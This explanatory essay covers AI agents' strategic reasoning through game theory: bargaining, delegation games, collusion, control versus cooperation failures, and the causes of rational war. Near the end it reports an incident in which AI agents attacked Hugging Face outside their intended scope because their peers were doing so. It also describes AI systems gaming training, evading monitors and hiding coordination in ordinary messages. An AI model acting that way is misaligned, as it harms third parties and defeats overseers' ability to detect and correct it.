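# Strategic capabilities of advanced AI systems: cooperation, commitment and manipulation

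## What does it mean for an AI system to reason strategically?

Strategic reasoning is the reasoning an agent needs when the result of its choice depends on what other agents choose. A driver merging onto a motorway needs it, as does a firm setting prices against a competitor, but someone solving a crossword does not. For decades AI systems met other agents mainly in games like chess and Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Today they also trade assets, set prices and negotiate purchases, where the parties can gain together as well as at each other's expense.

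An AI system's strategic capability is its skill at choosing well in such situations, whatever its objective (what it is actually trying to achieve). Many AI agents act on behalf of a person or an organisation, known as the agent's principal. The main tool for studying these situations is game theory, the mathematics of interdependent choices. Its basic ideas are easiest to see in an ordinary sale.

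### Two assistants and a bicycle

Suppose a woman wants to sell a used bicycle, a man wants to buy it, and each leaves the haggling to an AI assistant. She will not go below $60 and he will not go above $100. Economists call such limits reservation prices. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) makes the usual assumption that neither side knows the other's limit. Any price between $60 and $100 leaves both people better off than no sale.

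The seller's assistant has to name a price. Suppose it has narrowed the buyer's limit to either $70 or $100, and the buyer will accept any price up to his limit and otherwise walk away. Asking $70 earns the seller $10 above her own limit for certain. Asking $100 earns her $40 above it if the buyer's limit is $100 and nothing if it is $70, so the higher price is better on average only if the chance that his limit is $100 is more than one in four. Even if the assistant knows everything about the bicycle and its own principal, it still has to estimate that chance to decide what to ask.

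The buyer's assistant faces the same problem from the other side. At a price of $90, it can accept and gain $10, or offer $75 and gain $25 if the seller agrees. If a refusal ends the talks, the counter-offer has the higher expected gain only when the chance of agreement is above 40 percent. Each side's estimate also depends on the other's. A quick counter-offer suggests that the buyer is eager, so an assistant that foresees this inference has a reason to wait. A good model of the other side therefore has to include what that side believes about the assistant.

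AI systems already negotiate real sales. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic ran a week-long marketplace for its San Francisco staff in which its language model, Claude, negotiated for both buyers and sellers. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal*, the agents closed 186 deals, and the employees then exchanged the actual goods, including a snowboard. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* reports that Claude first interviewed each participant about what they wanted to sell and the lowest price they would take. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating models, explicitly prompts the buyer model to first infer the counterpart's hidden type from its price moves and language, and then choose the action with the highest expected payoff.

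### Games, payoffs and equilibria

A game, in the technical sense, consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff for each player from every combination of choices. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player wants an outcome. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of language models as bargainers, the buyer's payoff is the buyer's limit minus the price, and the seller's payoff is the price minus the seller's limit. The buyer submits a bid and the seller submits an ask at the same time. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise, there is no deal in that round.

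Suppose the buyer and seller play one round under these rules for the bicycle, and the seller will ask $80. The buyer's best response, the choice that gives him the highest payoff given what she does, is to bid exactly $80, because a lower bid loses the deal and a higher one raises the price. Her best response to a bid of $80 is also to ask $80. When every player's choice is a best response to the others', the choices form a Nash equilibrium, and nobody can gain by changing their own choice alone.

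But an ask and a bid of $65 also form a Nash equilibrium, as do an ask and a bid of $95. An equilibrium is stable, but it can be bad for everybody, and in some equilibria there is no sale. If she asks $110 and he bids $50, neither can make the sale happen alone without accepting a price beyond their own limit. A sale at any price between the two limits would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off.

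The bicycle sale is a mixed-motive game because the parties' interests partly agree and partly clash: both want a deal, but they want different prices. Most strategic situations are like this. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, point to a classification of the simplest games, which have two players with two choices each. It distinguishes 144 games by how each player ranks the four outcomes, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. However, when the researchers analysed citations, they found that around 10 to 15 percent of machine-learning papers' references to multi-agent work were to work on games of pure conflict, compared with 2 percent for economics papers.

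### The Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken

Two small games come up often in this literature. In each table below, the first number in a cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The first game is the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for A either way, and the same holds for B. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both to defect, which gives them 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

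The players need not be hostile or even selfish in the everyday sense. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, imagine two charitable funds with $10,000 each. Both value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units, and each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both give to the climate, each counts 40,000 units. If both clean their own streets, each counts only 30,000. If one gives to the climate and the other cleans its own streets, the first counts 20,000 and the second 50,000. Each fund therefore does better by cleaning its own streets whatever the other does, so both clean streets.

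Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. Swapping the two lowest payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma turns it into Chicken, where the worst result is the crash rather than being the only one to give way.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **A goes straight** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

In Chicken, neither player has a choice that is best whatever the other does. A should go straight if B will swerve, and swerve if B will go straight. This gives two equilibria, and each player prefers the one in which the other swerves. In a third equilibrium, both choose at random, going straight two times in three, and they crash in four cases out of nine. Even a perfect forecast of the other player does not remove the temptation to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in Chicken the best choice depends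 on that forecast, so each player has a reason to shape what the other expects.

### Four skills and their double use

Dafoe and his co-authors distinguish four capabilities that help agents escape such traps: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. They also warn that agents can use each one to coerce others or exclude outsiders.

Understanding covers an agent's grasp of what others know, want and are likely to do. A self-driving car does better for itself and everyone else on the road if it can tell whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it. An agent can also use the same skill to find a target's weak points. Deeper understanding can undo cooperation even without ill will. Suppose two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma for a fixed number of rounds. Both defect in the last round because there is no future cooperation to protect. Knowing this, they also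 have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Players who cannot reason that far ahead may keep cooperating and end up better off.

Communication works best where interests agree. If two agents only want to end up in the same place, either can announce where it is going, and the other has no reason to doubt it. In the game of Chicken, the announcement "I am going straight" is much less credible, because a driver who plans to swerve would make it too. To communicate well in mixed-motive settings, an agent has to learn to send messages that others believe and to tell honest messages from false ones, which are the same abilities it would need to deceive.

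Commitment may succeed where talk fails. To commit is to bind oneself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or carries a penalty. A promise or threat is credible if others have reason to believe that its maker will carry it out. Suppose A in the Prisoner's Dilemma can bind itself to cooperate if and only if B does. B then chooses between 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, so it does better by cooperating. In Chicken, a driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window leaves the other driver a choice between 1 for swerving and 0 for crashing. The other driver does better by swerving, which avoids the crash but gives the first driver 5. Whatever makes promises believable tends to make threats believable as well.

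The fourth capability concerns institutions, broadly understood, from the habit of driving on one side of the road to courts and constitutions. Institutions change the game itself, and one of the simplest changes is to have the same players meet repeatedly with no known end. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a strategy called grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. With the payoffs above, defecting against this strategy earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, while continued cooperation earns 3 each time. Cooperation is therefore better for a player who values each round more than half as much as the one before it. Repeated play can also sustain harmful cooperation, such as a price cartel, and Dafoe and colleagues mention that reputation systems on darkweb markets help criminals trust one another.

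### What sets AI players apart

Game theorists developed these ideas with people, firms and states in mind. One way AI systems differ from all of these is that they can be copies of each other. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that once a developer has paid to train a system, millions of instances of it can run. In Anthropic's marketplace, for example, Claude was on both sides of every deal.

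Philosophers have argued for half a century about how an agent should play the Prisoner's Dilemma against its own copy, and the question is still open. This may become a routine situation for software, though few humans ever face it. The standard argument is that the agent should defect, because its choice does not cause the copy to do anything. Followers of evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what one should expect given that one performs it, reply that the copy will almost certainly make the same choice, so the agent is in effect choosing between 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. On this view, with the payoffs above, cooperating is better even against an imperfect copy if the chance of a matching choice exceeds five in seven, about 71 percent.

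In principle, others can also inspect an AI system's code or its weights, the numbers set during training. This allows arrangements that people cannot make, including programs that read each other before they act. But people who have a large model's weights are still far from understanding what it will do, so for current systems the advantage is partly theoretical. A cruder form of inspection is to run a copy of the system and watch what it does. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine a financial regulator that places copies of trading agents in a simulated exchange and fines their owners real money if the copies use forbidden strategies. An agent that cannot tell the simulation from the real market may do best to avoid those strategies in both.

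How fast systems act and how many of them interact also matter. In the "flash crash" of 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by about 9 percent in a very short time, and high-frequency trading programs played a major part. In a smaller case a year later, two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept reacting to each other until both had a biology textbook listed at $24 million. The programs didn't need to be sophisticated to do this, because they reacted to each other faster than people were checking the prices.

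Finally, AI agents often act for principals, who may want different things. For example, two copies of the same assistant may bargain against each other for two people. Even if each copy serves its principal perfectly, the principals' aims still conflict, so these risks need separate treatment from the risk of an AI system having the wrong objective.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify what can go wrong among AI agents by whether the agents have the same objectives and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

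Miscoordination occurs when agents share an objective but fail to act in a way that achieves it. To demonstrate it, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old, on the driving rules of different countries. One learned the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned the Indian rule of pulling to the left. Both were supposed to clear the road. Either rule works when all drivers follow it, but the two models failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the fine-tuning.

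In conflict, agents with different but overlapping objectives fail to reach a Pareto improvement that was available to them. Conflicts range from wars and lawsuits to much smaller cases. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. One such assistant is convenient for its user, but if every diner has one, nobody can find a free table, even though the restaurants may be half empty that evening. All the diners would be better off if each assistant booked only one table.

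Collusion is cooperation at the expense of a third party, between agents that were meant to compete or act separately. German petrol stations began widely adopting adaptive pricing software in 2017. In a 2020 working paper, Assad and co-authors found that adoption raised margins by 9 percent at stations with competitors nearby, and by 28 percent in markets with just two stations. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the programs had learned to collude. We would expect collusion to raise margins where there is a rival to coordinate with, though the margins alone do not show how the programs arrived at the higher prices.

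Better AI will probably affect miscoordination, conflict and collusion differently. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as systems get better at communicating and at predicting one another, except when they have no time to communicate. Conflict and collusion come from the agents' incentives, and greater capability may make the results worse.

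## How do these risks differ from those of a wrong objective?

In the best-known account of AI risk, a machine has the wrong objective. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) quotes an early version from 1960, in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener describes a bottle factory that runs on a program for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt with a stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener worried most about machines that act too fast for anyone to interfere, because people must give them the right purpose at the start. Modern AI systems learn their objectives in training, and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes two ways this can go wrong: developers may reward a poor substitute for what they want, or a system may competently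 pursue the wrong goal in a new setting. AI alignment is the effort to prevent such failures.

AI systems can also do harm when each has exactly the objective its principal wants. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes AI agents that share an energy reserve. Each withdrawal may serve one agent's current demand, but if several agents do this, they drain the reserve and leave less for everyone later. A developer who tests each agent alone may find nothing wrong with any of them.

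A control failure occurs when an agent does not act as its principal prefers, because the agent has the wrong objective or is not competent enough. A cooperation failure occurs when agents reach a worse joint result than they could have reached.

### Two cars and two passengers

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models both failures mathematically. In a delegation game, each principal hands a decision to one agent, and the agents' choices together determine the outcome for all the principals. Every outcome therefore has two sets of payoffs, one for the agents and one for the principals.

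Their example has two self-driving cars with one passenger each. Each car can take the motorway (route A) or a road along the beach (route B). Route A has a payoff of 6 and route B a payoff of 2, but if both cars choose the same route, congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 on route A or 2 on route B. Suppose for now that each car's payoffs are also its passenger's.

| | Car 2 takes A | Car 2 takes B |
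|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 takes A** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **Car 1 takes B** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

If car 2 takes route A, car 1's passenger gets 3 on route A and 2 on route B. If car 2 takes route B, car 1's passenger gets 6 on route A and 0 on route B. Route A is better either way, and the same holds for car 2, so both cars take route A, the motorway, and each passenger gets 3. If the cars tossed a coin to decide which one takes the motorway, each passenger would get 6 half the time and 2 half the time, which is 4 on average. Both passengers would prefer the coin toss, but they end up in a traffic jam even though each car serves its passenger loyally and competently.

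The coin toss works only if the cars can bind themselves to the result. The car that loses gets 2 by taking the beach road, but it would get 3 by breaking the agreement and joining the other car on the motorway. Both cars also need to see the same coin. If each car chose at random on its own, with the same odds, their best strategy would be to take the motorway four times in five, which gives each passenger only 3.2 on average.

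In the researchers' version of the example, the passengers' payoffs differ from the cars' because the first passenger likes the scenery and would rather drive along the beach. Both passengers then do best if car 1 takes the beach road and car 2 takes the motorway, which gives them 4 and 6. But car 1 still has the payoffs in the table, so it takes the motorway, and the passengers get 2 and 3. This is a control failure, and a developer could fix it by giving car 1 its passenger's preferences. If the first passenger does want the motorway, car 1 already has the right objective, so this fix is not available.

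Someone watching from the roadside can't tell the two cases apart without knowing what the passengers wanted before the cars set off. Großmann warns that if people infer the intention from the bad result, they can call almost any harm "misalignment", and the word no longer explains anything.

### Four measures

Sourbut and colleagues split both control and cooperation into alignment, which concerns what the parties want, and capability, which concerns how good they are at getting it. This gives four measures, each ranging from 0 to 1.

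Individual alignment measures how similar an agent's preferences are to its principal's. Different numbers can express the same preferences, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit can express the same temperature. The measure therefore shifts and rescales both sets of payoffs to a common form before taking the distance between them. Individual alignment is 1 minus half that distance, so it is 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones. In the version with the passenger who likes scenery, car 1 scores 1/3 and car 2 scores 5/6.

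Individual capability is how well an agent responds to the others' choices. The score rises in proportion to the agent's payoff, from 0 for the worst it could get given those choices to 1 for the best. If car 2 takes the beach road, car 1 can get anything from 0 to 6. If car 1 takes the motorway nine times in ten, it gets 5.4 on average and scores 0.9. A car can get a perfect score with any objective, including one its passenger would hate.

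Collective alignment measures how close each agent's preferences come to the average welfare of the group, with more weight on agents whose preferences are stronger. It equals 1 only if all the agents have identical preferences. The two cars score 1/3, because both prefer to avoid a jam but each prefers to have the motorway to itself.

Collective capability is how far the agents can improve on selfish play. A score of 0 corresponds to the average payoff in the worst Nash equilibrium, which is 3 for the two cars, and a score of 1 to the best average payoff of any outcome, which is 4. Cars that act independently score 0, and cars that can arrange a binding coin toss score 1. The score doesn't depend on how the agents achieve the improvement.

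The researchers prove that any of the four measures can take any value while the other three stay the same, so good control does not guarantee good cooperation, or the other way round.

### Heavy losses under perfect control

Each passenger in the traffic jam loses only one point, but losses can be far larger. According to Lemma 2 of the paper, there are games with perfect individual alignment and capability in which the principals lose almost everything at stake in the only Nash equilibrium. The proof uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 0.99 if both cooperate and 0.01 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Defecting is better by 0.01 whatever the other player does, so two perfectly loyal and competent agents both defect, and each principal loses 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving the 0.99 closer to 1 and the 0.01 closer to 0 brings the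 loss as close to 100 percent as one likes.

This can happen even to principals whose interests are closely aligned, as Lemma 4 shows using the Traveller's Dilemma. In a common version, an airline loses two travellers' identical suitcases and asks each traveller separately to claim between $2 and $100. It pays both the lower of the two claims, plus $2 for whoever claimed less and minus $2 for the other. If both claim $100, both get $100. But claiming $99 against $100 earns $101, claiming $98 against $99 earns $100, and so on until both claim $2, which is the only Nash equilibrium. The travellers' payoffs never differ by more than $4, so they want almost the same outcomes. As the range of possible claims grows, collective alignment approaches 1, but the share of welfare that the travellers lose approaches 100 percent.

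Both lemmas show that such games are possible, but not how common they are, because the researchers picked payoffs that maximize the loss. The lemmas also assume that the agents reach a Nash equilibrium. In the Traveller's Dilemma, this can take nearly a hundred steps of reasoning, and agents that stop sooner may do better.

By contrast, agents with perfect individual and collective capability achieve the highest possible average of their own payoffs. If they are also perfectly aligned with their principals, then by Proposition 3 no principal could be made better off without making another worse off. Even then, the principals may not get the highest average welfare. Suppose two assistants have to schedule a meeting between a surgeon, who gains 10 from a morning meeting, and a student, who gains 4 from an afternoon meeting. The surgeon's assistant records her gain as 1, and the student's assistant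 records his as 4. Each assistant has its principal's preferences, because it ranks the two times correctly. But the afternoon has the higher total by the assistants' numbers (4 against 1), even though the morning would give the principals more (10 against 4). The assistants can be sure of achieving the highest total for their principals only if they all measure gains on the same scale. Somebody has to decide how much each person's gain counts on that scale, because aligning each assistant with its own principal doesn't determine it.

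### How much the principals can lose

The paper's main result, Theorem 1, puts an upper limit on the principals' loss. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

L ≤ (4K/n) · Σ mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r · [(W₀ − Wε) + (1 − CC)(Wmax − W₀)] + R

Here L is the best average payoff that the principals could have had, minus the average they actually get.

| Part of the formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| (4K/n) · Σ mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) | The effect of wrong objectives. For each of the n agents, the shortfall in individual alignment (IAᵢ) counts in proportion to the strength of the principal's preferences (mᵢ). K is a constant that depends on how one measures the distance between preferences. |
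| W₀ − Wε | The effect of individual mistakes: the agents' average payoff in the worst equilibrium with perfect responses, minus the worst average when they respond only as well as their individual capability ensures. |
| (1 − CC)(Wmax − W₀) | The effect of not working together: the gap between the best possible average and the worst equilibrium, times the shortfall in collective capability (CC). |
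| r | An exchange rate that converts the agents' payoffs into the principals'. |
| R | A remainder for agents that weigh their principals unevenly. With a suitable r, it is zero if all exchange rates are equal or if collective alignment is 1. |

In the two-car game with matching payoffs, individual alignment is perfect, the cars make no mistakes, r is 1 and R is 0, so the only remaining term is (1 − CC) × (4 − 3). If the cars have no collective capability, their passengers can therefore lose at most one point on average, which is exactly what they lose when both cars take the motorway.

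The theorem compares the result with the best available average, which is 4 for the two cars. Each passenger would ideally have the motorway alone and get 6. Proposition 7 puts an upper limit on the gap between this ideal and the best available average, and the limit grows as collective alignment falls. For the two cars, the limit is 2, which equals the actual gap. Better bargaining cannot close this gap, because the two passengers cannot both have an empty motorway.

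Small individual mistakes can also have large effects. By Lemma 5, for any level of error, however small, there is a game in which perfect play gives everyone their best result, but play with that much error can give them nearly the worst.

The researchers then checked these relationships on randomly generated games. They varied one measure at a time while holding the others at 0.9, and drew 25 games with about ten outcomes each for every value they tested. The principals' average payoff rose with each of the four measures. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the researchers attributed to coordination being easy in small games. The pattern held in games with up to about 1,000 outcomes, but the limits were looser in larger games and when the other measures were low.

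These experiments offer little evidence about real AI systems, because no AI agents played the games. Instead, the researchers selected the outcomes that fitted a given level of capability and averaged over them. They define collective capability by the welfare that agents achieve together, so it is not surprising that the principals did better when it was higher. In a separate test of estimating the measures from observed behaviour, alignment was much easier to infer than capability. To judge an agent's capability, one has to know what else it could have achieved and see it act both alone and with others. The model also gives each principal exactly one agent and does not let the principals act once the game starts.

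### From one system to many

Critch and Krueger reach a similar conclusion by considering how technology spreads. Once one person can delegate a task to one AI system, others will want to do the same, and many systems with similar abilities will soon be interacting. If the technology is powerful enough to threaten human survival, many groups will also want a say in how it is used. Critch and Krueger therefore doubt that oversight by a single person or institution will be satisfactory. They add that the combined behaviour of many systems and people could cause a catastrophe that is not attributable to any one system, a possibility they want to guard against but do not forecast. Their research programme still starts with one person and one AI system, so they see that work as necessary but incomplete.

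These risks can arise even if the AI systems are not agents with goals of their own. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, notes that people using powerful but narrow AI tools may also fail catastrophically to cooperate. He expects that the losses from failed bargaining could grow massively as the parties become more capable.

Some experimental evidence suggests that good individual behaviour does not carry over to groups. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks in two settings, a consultancy and a software company. The teams were better at achieving business goals but worse at following the rules of behaviour that developers had trained them to follow. Agents working on one part of a problem overlooked ethical limits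 that applied to the whole, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others.

However, Großmann points out that neither this study nor several similar ones established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. The agents in each team also worked on the same business task, so the experiment did not involve principals with competing interests. The experiment is evidence that developers need to test teams as well as individual agents, but it isolates cooperation failures less cleanly than the two-car game.

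### Could loyal systems still end up in conflict?

An AI system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its principal wants. Two such systems might fight because their principals told them to, in which case the problem lies with the principals. The harder question is whether they could end up in a conflict that neither principal would endorse after careful reflection.

For this to happen, the systems must lack an ability they need to avoid the conflict, or misunderstand their principals. For example, a faithful system may be unable to prove that it will keep a promise. It may also misjudge how bad its principal would find a conflict, or how its principal would want it to approach a difficult negotiation. Consulting the principals must also fail to prevent the conflict, either because the systems do not ask or because asking does not help.

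One objection is that highly capable systems would foresee the danger. A commenter on *If we solve alignment do we die anyway*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that every major party would have superhuman advice. If treating the situation as a winner-takes-all contest would clearly lead to disaster, and a cooperative alternative existed, the advisers should point this out.

This is a good answer to miscoordination, where a single warning may be enough because everyone wants the same thing. In the two-car game, though, each car does better by joining the jam even when both foresee it perfectly. The cars' advice would be useful before the journey, when they could recommend a binding coin toss that both passengers would have reason to accept. Foresight therefore helps if there is still time to set up such an arrangement and the other side takes part. A system that has already locked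 in its demands may be unable to act on better advice.

Loyal systems could also catch many misunderstandings by asking their principals before doing anything irreversible. But if car 1 asks its passenger, he will only confirm that he wants the motorway, and the car will be no closer to an agreement with car 2. Consultation also takes time, and pricing programs already react to each other faster than people check on them. Principals may also judge poorly. Negotiators, for example, often make the fixed-pie error of assuming that whatever one side gains, the other must lose. Finally, AI systems could unintentionally distort what their principals want, so that the principals' answers would no longer show what they would endorse on reflection.

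A more basic objection is that the conflict comes from the humans. The cars did not make both passengers want the motorway, and traffic rules might help them more than any change to the cars. This is a good reason to work on laws and institutions as well as on AI systems. But the passengers disagree only about who should have the motorway, and both would prefer a coin toss to a jam. Whether they get a coin toss depends partly on whether their cars can exchange messages and make binding promises. Developers decide whether the cars can do these things, and the passengers may have no influence over those decisions.

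Developers could instead give every system the same objective, such as the welfare of everyone affected. The systems would have no conflicting aims, but they could still fail to coordinate, as the language models trained on different countries' driving rules did. A negotiating assistant that does not take its user's side would also be hard to sell. Großmann argues that aligning a whole group of systems only moves the problem to the level of the group, because the group still has to deal with people, institutions and changing incentives.

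Future AI systems could do this research much faster than people can, which is a good reason to postpone questions that can wait. It is a weaker reason to postpone research that bears on decisions people will make early and find hard to reverse, such as adopting a design that cannot make credible promises.

### Spite and other faults of objective

In other cases, the conflict comes from the wrong objective. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton distinguishes conflict that is bad by the AI systems' own standards from conflict that is bad only by ours. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with broad abilities at or above the human level.) A spiteful system, which wants others to do worse, may not mind a conflict that its principal wants to avoid.

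Suppose each car in the two-car game tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other car's. If both take the motorway, the result is worth 0 to each car. A coin toss gives each car +4 half the time and −4 half the time, which also averages 0. The cars therefore gain nothing from agreeing to the coin toss, and better bargaining skills cannot help, although the toss would still give each passenger 4 on average instead of 3. If each car subtracts only half of the other's payoff, it gains half a point from the coin toss instead of the full point it would gain without spite, so a smaller obstacle is enough to prevent a deal. The passengers never asked for spite, so this is a control failure, even though the harm arises between the two agents.

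Developers could create such preferences by accident. If they train several systems in a shared environment and keep only the one with the highest score, a system can win by lowering its rivals' scores as well as by raising its own. Training may then favour systems that prefer their rivals to do badly, whatever else they want. Someone observing human evolution might have predicted from the competition among early humans that people would sometimes want to harm each other, even though the observer could hardly have predicted everything people would come to value.

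For this reason, developers may be able to reduce conflict even if they fail to give a system the right objective. They can avoid rewarding systems for beating each other, which removes one likely source of spite, without knowing what a system will end up wanting. This is far from certain to work, since training against one rival may not produce a general wish to harm others, in which case there is less to prevent. The change also has to come early, because once a system understands that it is in training and behaves well for that reason, further rewards may affect what it does without changing what it wants.

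Strategic capability can also make a wrong objective more dangerous. A system that can read a bargaining partner can use the same skill to predict what its overseers will notice. It might then behave as intended during training and pursue its own aims later. Critch and Krueger's list of capabilities that could make AI systems unstoppable includes the ability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources. Großmann cites one study in which monitoring became less reliable when agents knew they were being observed, and another in which agents hid their coordination inside ordinary-looking messages.

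Rivalry can make control failures more likely. Großmann notes that competitive pressure may favour systems that perform well or persist, even if they are less aligned. Critch and Krueger write that developers may enter unsafe races if they do not collaborate on oversight.

Both problems may have contributed to a recent incident. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the research organisation METR later called the attack a "misalignment incident". Großmann quotes one agent that noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". Testing that agent on its own might not have revealed how much its peers' behaviour would matter.

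## Why would capable agents miss a deal that both prefer?

People go to war, strike and sue each other over things they could have divided without a fight. Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that because war is costly and risky, rational states should be able to find a settlement they all prefer to fighting. He argued that the usual explanations for war don't show why they fail to find one.

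### The puzzle in numbers

Suppose two sides, A and B, dispute a resource worth 100 to each. If they fight, each has an equal chance of winning all of it and loses 20 whatever the result. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 to each side. Any split that gives A more than 30 and less than 70 also gives B more than 30, so both sides prefer it to a fight.

If one side is stronger, it can demand more, but there is still a deal that both prefer to fighting. If A wins with probability p, it prefers any share above 100p − 20 to fighting, and B prefers to let A have any share below 100p + 20. For any p between 20 and 80 percent, the gap between these limits is 40, which is what the two sides together would spend on the fight.

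This assumes both sides care only about their average result. A side that likes risk will want more than 30 to give up its chance at the whole resource, which leaves fewer acceptable splits. It also assumes they can divide the resource. Clifton suggests that two sides fighting over a holy site they cannot share could allocate it at random, and a coin toss is worth 50 to each side. As with the two cars, this works only if something binds the loser to the result, because the loser could still get 30 on average by fighting.

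According to *Rationalist Explanations for War*, essentially two mechanisms can explain why rational states fight even when both would prefer a deal. Either they have private information that they have an incentive to misrepresent, or they cannot commit to a deal. Clifton adds a third mechanism, miscoordination, in which rational agents may fail to settle on the same deal when several are available.

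### When one side hides its strength

Suppose B doesn't know whether A is ordinary or strong. An ordinary A wins half the time, as before, but a strong A wins 80 percent of the time. If A is strong, fighting is worth 0.8 × 100 − 20 = 60 to A and 0.2 × 100 − 20 = 0 to B. B makes a single offer, and A accepts if the offer is at least as good as fighting.

B has only two sensible offers. If it offers 60, either kind of A accepts, and B keeps 40 for certain. If it offers 30, an ordinary A accepts and B keeps 70, but a strong A fights and B gets 0. An offer between 30 and 60 gives an ordinary A more than necessary and still doesn't satisfy a strong one. Let q be the probability that A is strong. Offering 30 is better for B on average if

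70 × (1 − q) > 40, which means q < 3/7.

B therefore makes the low offer whenever it thinks the chance that A is strong is below about 43 percent. If the chance is 30 percent, the low offer earns B 49 on average instead of 40, but the two sides fight three times in ten. Each fight wastes 40, and both sides would have preferred a split of 65 for A and 35 for B.

Given what B knows, the low offer is better on average, so B hasn't made a mistake. A strong A cannot prevent the fight just by announcing its strength, because an ordinary A would also claim to be strong to get 60 instead of 30.

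A neutral mediator could prevent this fight by proposing 60 for A and 40 for B, which everyone would accept. But in 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a theorem, now named after them, showing that in some situations no mediator can secure every worthwhile deal. Suppose a buyer and a seller each know only their own limit, and neither can be sure that a sale is worthwhile. Then no set of rules can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer's limit is above the seller's, as long as taking part is voluntary and nobody outside the deal adds money. The seller gains by overstating her limit and the buyer by understating his. To make honesty worthwhile for both, they would have to receive more in total than the sale itself is worth. If both limits are equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100, even the best rules miss every sale with a joint gain of less than $25.

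### When the balance of power is about to shift

Two sides may also fight when neither has information to hide. Suppose A and B are equally strong today, but both know that A's chance of winning will soon rise to 90 percent, and they can settle the split only after that. A later fight would be worth 0.1 × 100 − 20 = −10 to B, so A could leave B with nothing and B would still not fight. Even a split in proportion to their chances of winning would give B only 10. Fighting today is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 to B, so B fights now unless A can bind itself to leave B at least 30.

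A would want to make this promise, because A could keep 70 if B believed it but would get only 30 on average if B attacked today. However, A will have no reason to keep the promise once A is stronger, and B knows this. *War as a Commitment Problem*, a 2006 article by the political scientist Robert Powell, focuses on problems of this kind.

A small shift in power is less likely to prevent a deal. If the later split follows each side's chance of winning, B expects 50 without a shift and will accept any shift that reduces its share by less than the 20 it would lose by fighting. B therefore attacks today only if A's chance of winning will rise above 70 percent. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, cites later work by Fearon suggesting that rational agents may still be able to avoid war by bargaining during a gradual shift. Goldstein's examples of sudden shifts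 include Iraq's nuclear programme, which Israel tried to stop by bombing an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

Sometimes a deal would itself change the two sides' bargaining power. If they are bargaining over a hill that commands the surrounding country, whoever gets the hill becomes stronger and can demand more next time. A side may therefore refuse to give up the hill, even for a generous offer of something else.

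### When each side has its own idea of fairness

Even if neither side hides anything and both can keep promises, A and B still have to choose one of the splits between 30 and 70. The obvious choice here is 50–50 because the dispute is so symmetrical, but other disputes have several reasonable answers.

Economists have proposed general rules for choosing a deal, called bargaining solutions. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, where a side's gain is what it gets from the deal minus what it would get without one. In the example, this product is (A's share − 30) × (B's share − 30). The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

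Now suppose B's laws forbid it to sign away more than 54 of the 100 units, although A could still win all of them in a fight. The Nash solution remains 50–50, because gains of 20 and 20 have a product of 400 and every other split has a smaller product. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution changes, even though 50–50 is still possible, because A can now gain at most 24 (54 − 30) while B can still gain up to 40 (70 − 30). It gives A 45 units and B 55, so each gets 62.5 percent of its maximum gain (15 out of 24 for A and 25 out of 40 for B).

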